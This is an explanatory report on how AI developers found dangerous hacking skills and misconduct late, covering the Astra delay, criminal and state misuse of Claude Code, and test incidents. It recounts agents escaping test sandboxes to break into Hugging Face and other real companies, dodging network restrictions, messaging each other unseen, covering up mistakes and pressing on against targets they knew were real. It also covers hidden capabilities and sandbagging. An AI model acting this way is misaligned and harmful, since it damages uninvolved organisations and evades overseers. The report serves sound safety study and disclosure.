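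Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may be the first time a leading developer has publicly slowed down a model specifically because of its hacking skill. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public for much the same reason four months earlier, so this is true only if slowing work on a model is counted separately from restricting its release. Hacking skill may not have been the only reason for the delay. OpenAI had just described how its models broke out of a hacking test, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that staff had said earlier that week that the company was already slowing its testing to improve security.

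The pause led OpenAI to move tests into isolated environments and extend its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Previously, it had required monitoring only for training and evaluations. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors, which helps explain why a company might not monitor every model by default.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the pause, and limited access to its most powerful hacking features. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. The delay gave OpenAI time to strengthen its safeguards, but was probably too short for outsiders to test them thoroughly.

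### Late discoveries, or tests that worked?

Both developers learned of the hacking skill before the general public could use it. By that measure the testing worked, and considerably better than it had for step-by-step prompting in GPT-3. Software maintainers also got a chance to use Mythos Preview for defence before attackers had anything similar. But harm can begin with internal use, and the testing did less well at revealing the skill before that point.

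| Finding | First access | When the developer knew |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's hacking skill | Staff, 24 February | Probably March, and by 7 April at the latest |
| Mythos Preview's reckless behaviour | Staff, 24 February | After 24 February, and by 7 April at the latest |
| Astra's hacking skill | Public release on 3 September, with earlier use inside OpenAI | 6 August for the possibility, by 1 September for confirmation |

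The reckless behaviour is the clearest case of late discovery. Anthropic had tested for it, but its test did not detect it, and staff then used the model on real systems for up to 42 days before the company described the problem publicly. Some outside pilot users also had early versions. Monitored internal use should count as exposure, even if it produces good evidence, because it can do real damage. The model shut down evaluations that belonged to real colleagues, and an early version posted internal technical material on a public website. Anthropic makes a version of the argument that monitored internal use is itself a kind of test, perhaps the best kind, because a model can't behave differently in a test if it is doing real work. The concern that models behave differently in tests is reasonable, since in about 29% of the transcripts from the company's main behaviour tests, Mythos Preview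 privately considered that it might be in a test.

The hacking skill is closer to a borderline case of late discovery. Anthropic expected a powerful model, gave it to staff, and learned within weeks how well it could hack, which the company could reasonably consider quick. However, the 24-hour review took place because Anthropic feared the model would damage internal systems, and a model's ability to break into systems bears directly on that risk. By the company's own reasoning, it should have measured that skill before 24 February.

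The Astra case looks more like successful testing than late discovery, because OpenAI acted within days of the results and had a month to prepare before release. The main uncertainty is how long staff had been using the model with tools before August.

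## What did misuse and incidents reveal that tests had not?

Anthropic and OpenAI measured the hacking skill of Mythos Preview and Astra before the public could use either model. Other discoveries came from unplanned events, such as crimes people committed with models already on sale and tests in which a model attacked a real company. Such events can reveal a skill that no test had measured or show that a model will use a known skill unasked. In some cases the event revealed neither, and the developer only learned of something that had happened months earlier.

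### Criminal use of Claude in 2025

The most serious case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) involved Claude Code, a programming tool that can run commands as well as write code. A criminal used it to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude did much of the hacking, chose which data to take, and worked out how much to demand based on the victims' finances.

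Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), a summary of the same findings, describes two cases in which the criminals had little skill. In one, a criminal used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. In the other, North Korean workers who couldn't otherwise write basic code got jobs at large American technology companies and kept them with Claude's help.

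Anthropic doesn't explain how it noticed the extortion. After noticing it, the company banned the accounts and only then began building an automated filter for this kind of activity, which suggests that its existing filters weren't catching it reliably. Outsiders supplied the first leads on the North Korean accounts, through public reporting and information shared privately between companies.

The ransomware seller first advertised in January 2025. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the company's first hacking evaluations to February 2025, when it gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 the 40 challenges in Cybench. If the seller was already relying on Claude in January, someone was making money from the skill before Anthropic began these tests.

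Still, writing ransomware is mostly ordinary programming, and Claude's ability to program was already well known. The case gave new evidence about uplift, because Anthropic judged that the seller couldn't have built working ransomware without Claude. That is a larger effect than the biology trials found for novices. But Anthropic based this judgement on the seller's requests and had no comparison group working without a model.

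### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and traced it to what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The attackers built a scaffold around Claude Code that let the model look for weaknesses, exploit them and sort the stolen data. Humans chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Because Anthropic had trained the model to refuse such requests, the attackers deceived it about the purpose of the work.

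Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, with humans stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. It based the estimate on the number, speed and pattern of the requests. At the peak, the scaffold made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could match. The company first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the day after publication.

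This heavy use eventually exposed the attackers, but only after they had launched the campaign. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and warning the affected organisations. It hasn't published the campaign's start date, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long the campaign went undetected.

Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had already shown models' hacking skill doubling in six months, but that it was struck by how quickly attackers had used that skill on a large scale. The attackers relied mainly on standard hacking tools that anyone can download. Claude ran many of these tools at once and decided what to do with the results. A test like Cybench can't measure how much this helps an attacker, because each challenge is a separate puzzle and it includes no comparison of what a group of hackers achieves with and without the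 model.

### Did Claude really do 80–90% of the work?

Several security researchers doubted the estimate. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others recognise the attack, and said existing defences could already detect the methods Anthropic described. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who asked why a model would give attackers 90% of what they wanted when other users got obstruction and hallucinations. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture".

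The lack of evidence is a better objection to the estimate than LeCun's. He worked for a competitor, and a company's possible motive for publishing an estimate doesn't make it wrong. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary software could have done. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, explained in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Anthropic had shared the technical traces privately with other companies. That helped defenders but didn't let the public check the estimate.

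Klein also said that humans had built the scaffold, and that this was the hardest part. Whether to count it makes a large difference. If A is the time Claude spent on the attacks, H the time its operators spent, and F the time people spent building the scaffold, then

Claude's share = A / (A + H + F)

Anthropic gives two examples of stages in an attack. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a human for five to twenty minutes. Claude therefore did between 86% and 99% of the work by time, leaving out the time people spent building the attack framework, so a share of 80–90% is plausible for the attacks alone. Including the building work could change the share a lot. In a hypothetical case where Claude worked for 100 hours, the operators for 15 and the builders for 100, Claude's share would be 87% without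 the building work and 47% with it. Hours are also a crude measure, since a program can spend much of its time waiting for a scan to finish.

The model also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Klein thought the campaign would have taken about ten people without the model, and agreed that it was not fully automatic. Claude probably let a few skilled people do the work of a larger team, which matters even if the exact percentage is wrong.

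Building a custom scaffold has since become less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found the same approach among state-backed groups, criminals and lone individuals. Much of the software needed is now free to download, so later attackers can skip most of the work that Klein described. In one case, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

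Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, during this period, though its monitoring could have missed some. In a separate incident, an attacker used a stolen access key to Claude for about three weeks.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In the misuse cases, people wanted the attacks to happen, but no human chose the target of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

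OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, the set of known software flaws on which Anthropic had also tested Mythos Preview. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full hacking skill, and they worked as agents with tools and long periods of time. They got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July to look for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

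OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows what the company knew at each stage. The last column gives the number of days until OpenAI connected its own models to the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | What happened or what staff learned | Days before recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent tries and fails to get around the limits on its internet access | 73 |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and sees agents using the internet without permission | 55 |
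| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, which they decide not to stop | 23 |
| 5 July | After an outage and another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service | 15 |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the hacking tests after making repairs | 13 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 4 |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | 3 |
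| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity on its internal systems | 1 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | 0 |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. The company had detected the attack largely with its own AI tools, but eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* notes that it didn't yet know which model was responsible. Hugging Face and OpenAI worked that out by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

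The known delay between the first problem and OpenAI's recognition of it grew as more information came out. In late July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* could establish only that the delay was at least a week. Two OpenAI researchers then described the events of May and June at a security conference. After their talk, Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* concluded that OpenAI had been "completely oblivious" for most of that time.

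The later technical report shows that one team had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or what it meant. They repaired the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The monitoring had produced useful warnings, but the people who could have stopped the tests didn't connect them.

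How late the discovery was depends on what OpenAI needed to know. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its models had begun breaking into Hugging Face. But by 5 July it had good evidence that its agents could take over a system they were only supposed to use, and some staff had seen them break the rules on internet access almost six weeks before that. Staff had also correctly traced the June alert to agents in a hacking test, which suggests the warning was clear at the time.

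### Skill and conduct in the Hugging Face case

OpenAI was testing these models because it already knew they were good at hacking, and it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. The intrusion added evidence from a real company whose staff were watching for attacks, whereas AISI's simulated company network had no active defenders. It also showed separate agents working together on a long attack without any tool for coordinating. However, the agents benefited from some Hugging Face users' mistakes with their credentials, so the intrusion doesn't show that they could break into any company they chose.

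The bigger discovery was about what the models were inclined to do. OpenAI had asked them to exploit flaws in test software, but they attacked a company unrelated to the task. OpenAI later found that this kind of behavior had become more frequent during the research model's training.

The test's difficulty also seems to have mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A tester who looked only at final scores would have recorded these tasks as failures and missed what the agents did while attempting them.

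After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In early results, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers, so the public was probably much less likely to encounter this behaviour than the testers were. But OpenAI built the test with the incident in mind, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of misconduct that nobody has yet seen.

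Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave reporters a more general explanation in July. He said models are now good at so many things that a company can lose track "of any one dimension that they're actually very capable at" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). That may be true in general, but it's a poor explanation for this case, since OpenAI was measuring the skill the agents used.

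### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests for similar incidents. The company began the review on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. The earliest dated to April.

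Each incident began with a fictional hacking challenge in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database of real information, in four runs | Recognised that the system was real but continued |
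| Claude Mythos 5 | Put malicious software online, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour | Considered that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 real targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

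Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the main problem was the test setup, not the models' aims. This view is reasonable because the models had instructions to break into something and false information about where they were. Realistic targets are also normal in such tests, so a company that looks real may not be.

This explains how the models reached real systems better than it explains what they did there. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system, and in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. A human tester in the same position should have stopped and asked. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it had concluded about its surroundings. Misconfiguration was probably the main cause, but the incidents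 also showed that the models tended to continue when the evidence called for stopping.

The company is somewhat encouraged that its newest model stopped by itself, but acknowledges that this is weak evidence because the three models faced different challenges and different signs that the targets were real. The newest model had already broken into a company before it stopped.

None of this required a new skill. The models used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, and Anthropic already had much stronger evidence of what Mythos-class models could do. It was late in discovering the incidents themselves. The earliest happened in April, between 85 and 114 days before Anthropic identified it, depending on the exact day. The evidence was in the company's own records all that time, and finding it took about a day once someone looked. Mythos Preview's reckless behaviour during internal use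 had already given Anthropic a reason to look.

The six runs amount to about one in every 23,500, but that rate isn't an estimate of how often Claude would attack a real company. It depends on how many runs had an open connection and a real target within reach, and Anthropic hasn't published either number. Four of the six runs came from the same challenge, which suggests that the behaviour may be common in some circumstances and almost absent in others.

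### Meta, the AI Security Institute and Google

In a similar incident, disclosed by Meta on 5 August, the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model reached the internet during a hacking test and attacked another organisation, as US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) recounted in a letter to the company. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta said Irregular, a contractor, had misconfigured the test. Irregular was also involved in Anthropic's incidents, so the two companies' cases are not independent evidence that models in general behave this way. The disclosure mainly revealed that the model attacked a real target without being asked to, and Meta hasn't shown that the attack used a skill the company had previously missed.

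That month the UK AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 had attacked a real target during its tests. The model submitted a malicious change to an open-source software project, whose owner spotted and rejected it. Anthropic had already described Mythos 5 putting malicious software online, so neither the skill nor the behaviour was new, but the second case makes it less likely that the first was peculiar to one challenge.

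Google had found three incidents of its own by July but didn't disclose them until the Wall Street Journal asked about them in September, according to Willison (2026). In each case the model broke into a protected system and stopped after determining that the system belonged to a real company. Google thought a public announcement was unnecessary because the model had caused no harm. As a result, other developers and testing companies didn't learn that Google's tests had the same problem until about two months after Google did.

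## What did tests during development miss, and why?

OpenAI tested GPT-3's arithmetic and had security experts try GPT-4 on software flaws. Anthropic spent 24 hours looking for bad behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview. Each result was too low, too reassuring or soon out of date. Six causes account for most such misses, and developers can remove some much more easily than others.

### No test for the skill

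Tests during development missed some capabilities because nobody had thought to test for them. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals didn't consider whether its software could design poisons until a conference invitation prompted it to. Such misses are hard to quantify because there is no early score to compare with a later one.

Anthropic's automated behaviour tests of Mythos Preview covered a wide range of situations, but they started from ones that someone at the company had imagined. Anthropic wrote about 1,150 scenario descriptions, largely by hand, and then ran 2,300 sessions in which another AI model played the user and usually simulated the tools too.

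A developer can partly avoid this problem by reading records of what a model does when nobody is testing for anything in particular. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise and rate several hundred thousand records from Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. The most notable finding was that the model occasionally got past network restrictions and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. The tasks hadn't called for this skill, so scores would not have revealed it.

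*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes similar work at AISI, which increasingly studies what models do during tests as well as how often they succeed. Reading records helps only if readers understand what they see and tell the right people. Some OpenAI staff saw agents breaking the rules on internet access weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but the tests continued.

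### Weak prompts and missing tools

Poor instructions, a missing tool or faulty software around a model can make it fail at something it is able to do. GPT-4o failed many high-school hacking tasks until Palisade Research improved its setup.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such improvements on a common scale. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a general-knowledge test aren't the same amount of progress. The researchers therefore estimated how much additional training computation would have produced each improvement, and called this the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with computation C scores p, and scores a higher p* once it has a calculator. If a model without a calculator would need computation C′ to reach p*, then

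compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One example is Toolformer, a fairly small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation. Learning to use tools therefore improved Toolformer's results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

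| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Computation per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | The same |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tasks, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
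| An agent scaffold | More than 10 on HumanEval, the programming test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. The extra training, where a technique needed any, typically cost less than 1% of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computing cost of training GPT-4, and 0.01% of that is $5,000. A developer that skips a few thousand dollars' worth of work can therefore miss a skill it would expect only from a much larger model, and an outsider can find that skill for the same price.

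The figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments, so many of the gains are lower bounds. A calculator also helps only with certain problems, while more training improves nearly everything, so a gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as good overall as one with 20 times the training. Multiplying the gains together would also be a mistake, because the survey couldn't establish how much several techniques add in combination.

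METR (2024) compared how much a developer's post-training improves a model with how much outsiders can improve it afterwards. It gave a series of agents built on GPT-4 the same 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple web service or answering a difficult question. In a basic scaffold, the base model succeeded 5% of the time (±2 points), and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time (±6 points). METR puts this gain at 26 percentage points before rounding, about as much as its best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

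METR then changed the scaffold, adding tools, better prompts and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose by another 8 points, to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two popular ready-made agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so a tester can easily lower a score by accident.

These results suggest that a developer should train a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before testing it. This is good advice, although METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and suspected that the model's 5% was too low. METR also tentatively suggested that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has done this training competently, but that conclusion has held up less well. METR did not have full access to the model's weights for fine-tuning, and it expected that plenty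 of improvement was still possible. Nine months later, Palisade got a much larger gain on hacking tasks, also by working on a model that OpenAI had already finished.

In a more recent example, changing the scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's best result on one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills. The task is to make a piece of code run as fast as possible. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to 8 hours of human work, and a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold in the standard scaffold, just below the 8-hour mark, and 427-fold in an experimental one, well above the 40-hour mark. Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, reached 399-fold in the standard scaffold. These are best results rather than averages, so luck may have played some part.

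Even the choice of tasks can hide a skill. In Anthropic's Firefox exploit test, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after the company removed the two most exploitable flaws. Anthropic read a few transcripts and suspects that the model had recognised those flaws as promising but couldn't exploit them. Once they were gone, it explored the others more thoroughly.

People who read published scores often can't check for any of this. Among the papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 21.2% disclosed whether the researchers had turned the model's reasoning on.

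### Refusals that hide ability

Tests that count refusals as failures can greatly underestimate what a model is able to do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much removing safeguards increases the dangerous capabilities that open models show, and found that the increase was greater in larger models.

Developers can avoid this error because they control the training. Anthropic ran its biology tests of Mythos Preview on both the normal model and a "helpful-only" version that it had not trained to refuse. It ran the automated tests on several snapshots and reported the highest score from any of them. The highest of several noisy scores slightly overstates a model's ability, but this is safer than understating it.

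Testers can see when a model refuses, but a model may also have a skill that it doesn't show. Testers have found few natural examples of this to study, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made their own in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the programming experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to bring the skill back by fine-tuning the model on good answers, without using the password.

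For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a page of code. Fine-tuning on one type of problem also restored performance on other types, and sometimes brought back a skill that the researchers had locked with a different password.

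Examples from a weak model worked less well. Training on them made the locked model better than the weak model but did not restore its full ability, however many examples were used. When the researchers had only weak examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the skill, provided the examples weren't too bad.

Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden these skills by fine-tuning, so it is not surprising that more fine-tuning uncovered them. They partly answered this objection by training some models from scratch with the password in place, which gave broadly similar results. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) introduced a new way of hiding a skill. They reported that prompting worked reasonably well on ordinary password-locked models, but that only further training uncovered the skills hidden by the new method.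 A tester who can use only prompts may therefore miss a skill that a tester who can also train the model would find.

The extra training may also teach the model something new, in which case the test result would describe a different model from the one the developer plans to release. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* addresses this by severely limiting how much of the model the training can change. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the base model and a fully fine-tuned one, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. So few parameters can hardly store a new skill, so most of the skill was presumably already in the model. *Bits That Count* reaches a similar conclusion by measuring the amount of information in the training examples. When a model already has a skill, a few bits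 of information from one example can unlock much of its best performance.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) turns this idea into a test. The researchers fine-tune a model for 100 steps while changing only a random fraction p of its parameters, and repeat this for several values of p. They then calculate

R = (score when training changes a fraction p) / (score when training changes everything)

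and compare it with the same ratio for control models of similar size that they believe lack the behaviour. A model that learns the behaviour unusually well from tiny changes probably had it already. The need for controls is a weakness, because the developer of the most capable model yet trained may have no comparable model that is known to lack the skill.

A model might also underperform on purpose. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes that models have done this in research, but Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview in internal use found no instance of it. There is only weak evidence that a developer has missed a dangerous skill for this reason.

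### Too few attempts or too little computing time

Tests can miss a skill if they allow too few attempts. For example, o3 found a previously unknown Linux flaw for Sean Heelan, but a test with only a few attempts probably would have missed this ability. A limit on tokens has a similar effect, because a model that runs out of tokens gets the same score as one that lacks the skill.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much such limits matter outside hacking. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than usual on five tests.

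| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit, in tokens | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
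| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models. The researchers used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems. The small gains on software engineering are only partly reassuring, because the usual limits on those tests were already high and a different scaffold might have made better use of the extra tokens.

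Letting a model submit more than one answer helped on every test. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they didn't. A tester therefore has to decide which condition better matches the danger being tested. Feedback is realistic for hacking, but someone following a biological protocol may wait weeks to learn that a step has failed, so a test with instant feedback would exaggerate what that person could do.

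Newer models benefited mostly by solving tasks that older ones couldn't solve at all, and by solving them more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets.

### Saturated tests

Once a model solves nearly everything on a test, further improvement barely changes its score. In the standard formula for test scores, the success rate depends on the model's ability minus the tasks' difficulty. With the curve's steepness set to 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty solves 50% of the tasks, and a model two units better solves 88%. If the first model is already three units above the difficulty, it solves 95%, and the same improvement raises that only to 99%. On a test with 35 tasks, like Anthropic's version of Cybench, this is a difference of one or two tasks, which could easily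 be due to chance.

When a model saturates a test, developers can tell that it is good but not how good, which matters if a capability threshold lies above the highest level the test can measure. Anthropic had used a set of automated research tasks to show that its models could not yet greatly speed up AI research. Mythos Preview did so well on them that, in the company's words, the set "no longer provides evidence that capabilities are short of the thresholds of interest".

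Anthropic tried to compensate by combining hundreds of tests into one index with a version of the same formula. But most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its position on the index was quite uncertain. The company's progress had clearly sped up, but estimates of the factor ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which earlier model it took as the turning point. Anthropic also asked 18 members of staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolds. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents. It relied largely on its own judgment from using the model, which may well be right but is hard for outsiders to check.

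### Test sessions unlike real use

A test session is usually short and tidy, while real work can last for hours on computers with faults, passwords and other people's files. A model that behaves well in tests may not behave well in real work. This is the main reason Anthropic's 24-hour review missed Mythos Preview's reckless behaviour.

Test results also depend on the skill of the tester, even when the tester is a program. Anthropic normally uses an older model to run its automated sessions. When it used Mythos Preview instead, the new model was far more effective, eliciting more surprising and worrying behaviour in more realistic situations. Earlier reviews by weaker models presumably missed some of the behaviour they were meant to find. Anthropic has also begun to give the model under test real tools on isolated computers, and some sessions include copies of the company's internal code.

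Realism doesn't solve the problem of rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of sessions, the chance that a single session doesn't show it is 1 − p. If the sessions are independent, the chance that n of them all fail to show it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in one session in a million, a tester who runs 10,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance takes about three million sessions. In general, if a behaviour occurs at a rate of p per session, a tester needs about 3/p sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who sees nothing in n sessions can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 3/n.

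Through monitoring, Anthropic found that early versions of Mythos Preview covered up something they had done wrong in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. Even if the company's 2,300 automated sessions had perfectly matched real use, they would have had at most about a 0.2% chance of including such a case. A test of that size can be expected to catch only behaviour that occurs at least once in about 770 sessions.

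Running three million sessions would cost $30 million at $10 each, the average cost of an attempt in AISI's hacking tests with the larger budget. Users reach that many sessions through ordinary use. Over ten million sessions, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about ten times.

A tester can find rare behaviour in far fewer sessions by recreating the circumstances in which it occurs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it lacks a permission it needs. If it lacks the permission in one session in a thousand, and misbehaves in one in a thousand of those, it misbehaves in one session in a million. A tester who always withholds the permission would need about 3,000 sessions to be likely to see the misbehaviour, instead of three million. Mythos Preview's attempts to get around restrictions were most common when it lacked access or when a fault blocked its work. Anthropic has since added test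 sessions that continue from real ones that went wrong, but it knew which circumstances to recreate only because the behaviour had already occurred.

### What more effort can fix

More effort would remove most of the misses caused by poor prompts, missing tools, refusals and tight budgets. The work costs little compared with training a model, and testers know how to do it. The AI Security Institute's protocol for elicitation experiments is essentially a checklist. Its researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They look for gross failures, check that the model can use its tools properly, and work through the prompting methods that might help. They also report what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it.

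This effort can also inflate scores. If a tester keeps adjusting the prompts until the model passes a set of tasks, the final score partly reflects those adjustments. The institute's checklist therefore covers data leakage, and under METR's guidelines (2024), testers develop their methods on one set of tasks and take the final score from another.

Effort also helps with saturation, but a harder test is useful only until models catch up with it. Effort becomes less effective as models overtake the people who write and mark the tests. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden skill exceeds anything a person can demonstrate. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that a model might do a task best by a method no human would use, in which case training it to copy people could lower its score. This worry is serious for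 biology, where the best available judges are human experts, but smaller for hacking, because a computer can check the result whatever the method.

More testing before release can't reveal what a model will do with tools that don't exist yet, so the usual answer is to add a safety margin. METR's guidelines aim for a score that includes the improvements someone could plausibly make after the test, and Davidson and colleagues suggest applying safeguards before a model reaches the level of capability considered dangerous. Choosing the size of the margin is largely guesswork, as the wide range of compute-equivalent gains shows.

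Effort also cannot guarantee that someone will think of every dangerous skill, or make it practical to wait for every one-in-a-million event. For these reasons, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that a developer should publish its result as a lower bound, explain how it obtained it, and keep monitoring the model wherever it still can. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of that monitoring, so others will have to find whatever its tests missed.

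## What can tests on an unfinished model show?

Most of the misses so far came from tests of finished or nearly finished models. Developers could also test the checkpoints they save throughout training. If a checkpoint already has a dangerous skill, a good test can find it early. But developers mainly want to know what the model will be able to do after more training, which they have to forecast.

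### Why loss is easier to forecast than skill

During pre-training, developers track the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p. This is about 2.3 for a token the model gave a 10% chance and 0.1 for one it gave a 90% chance. The overall loss is the average over all the tokens in the text.

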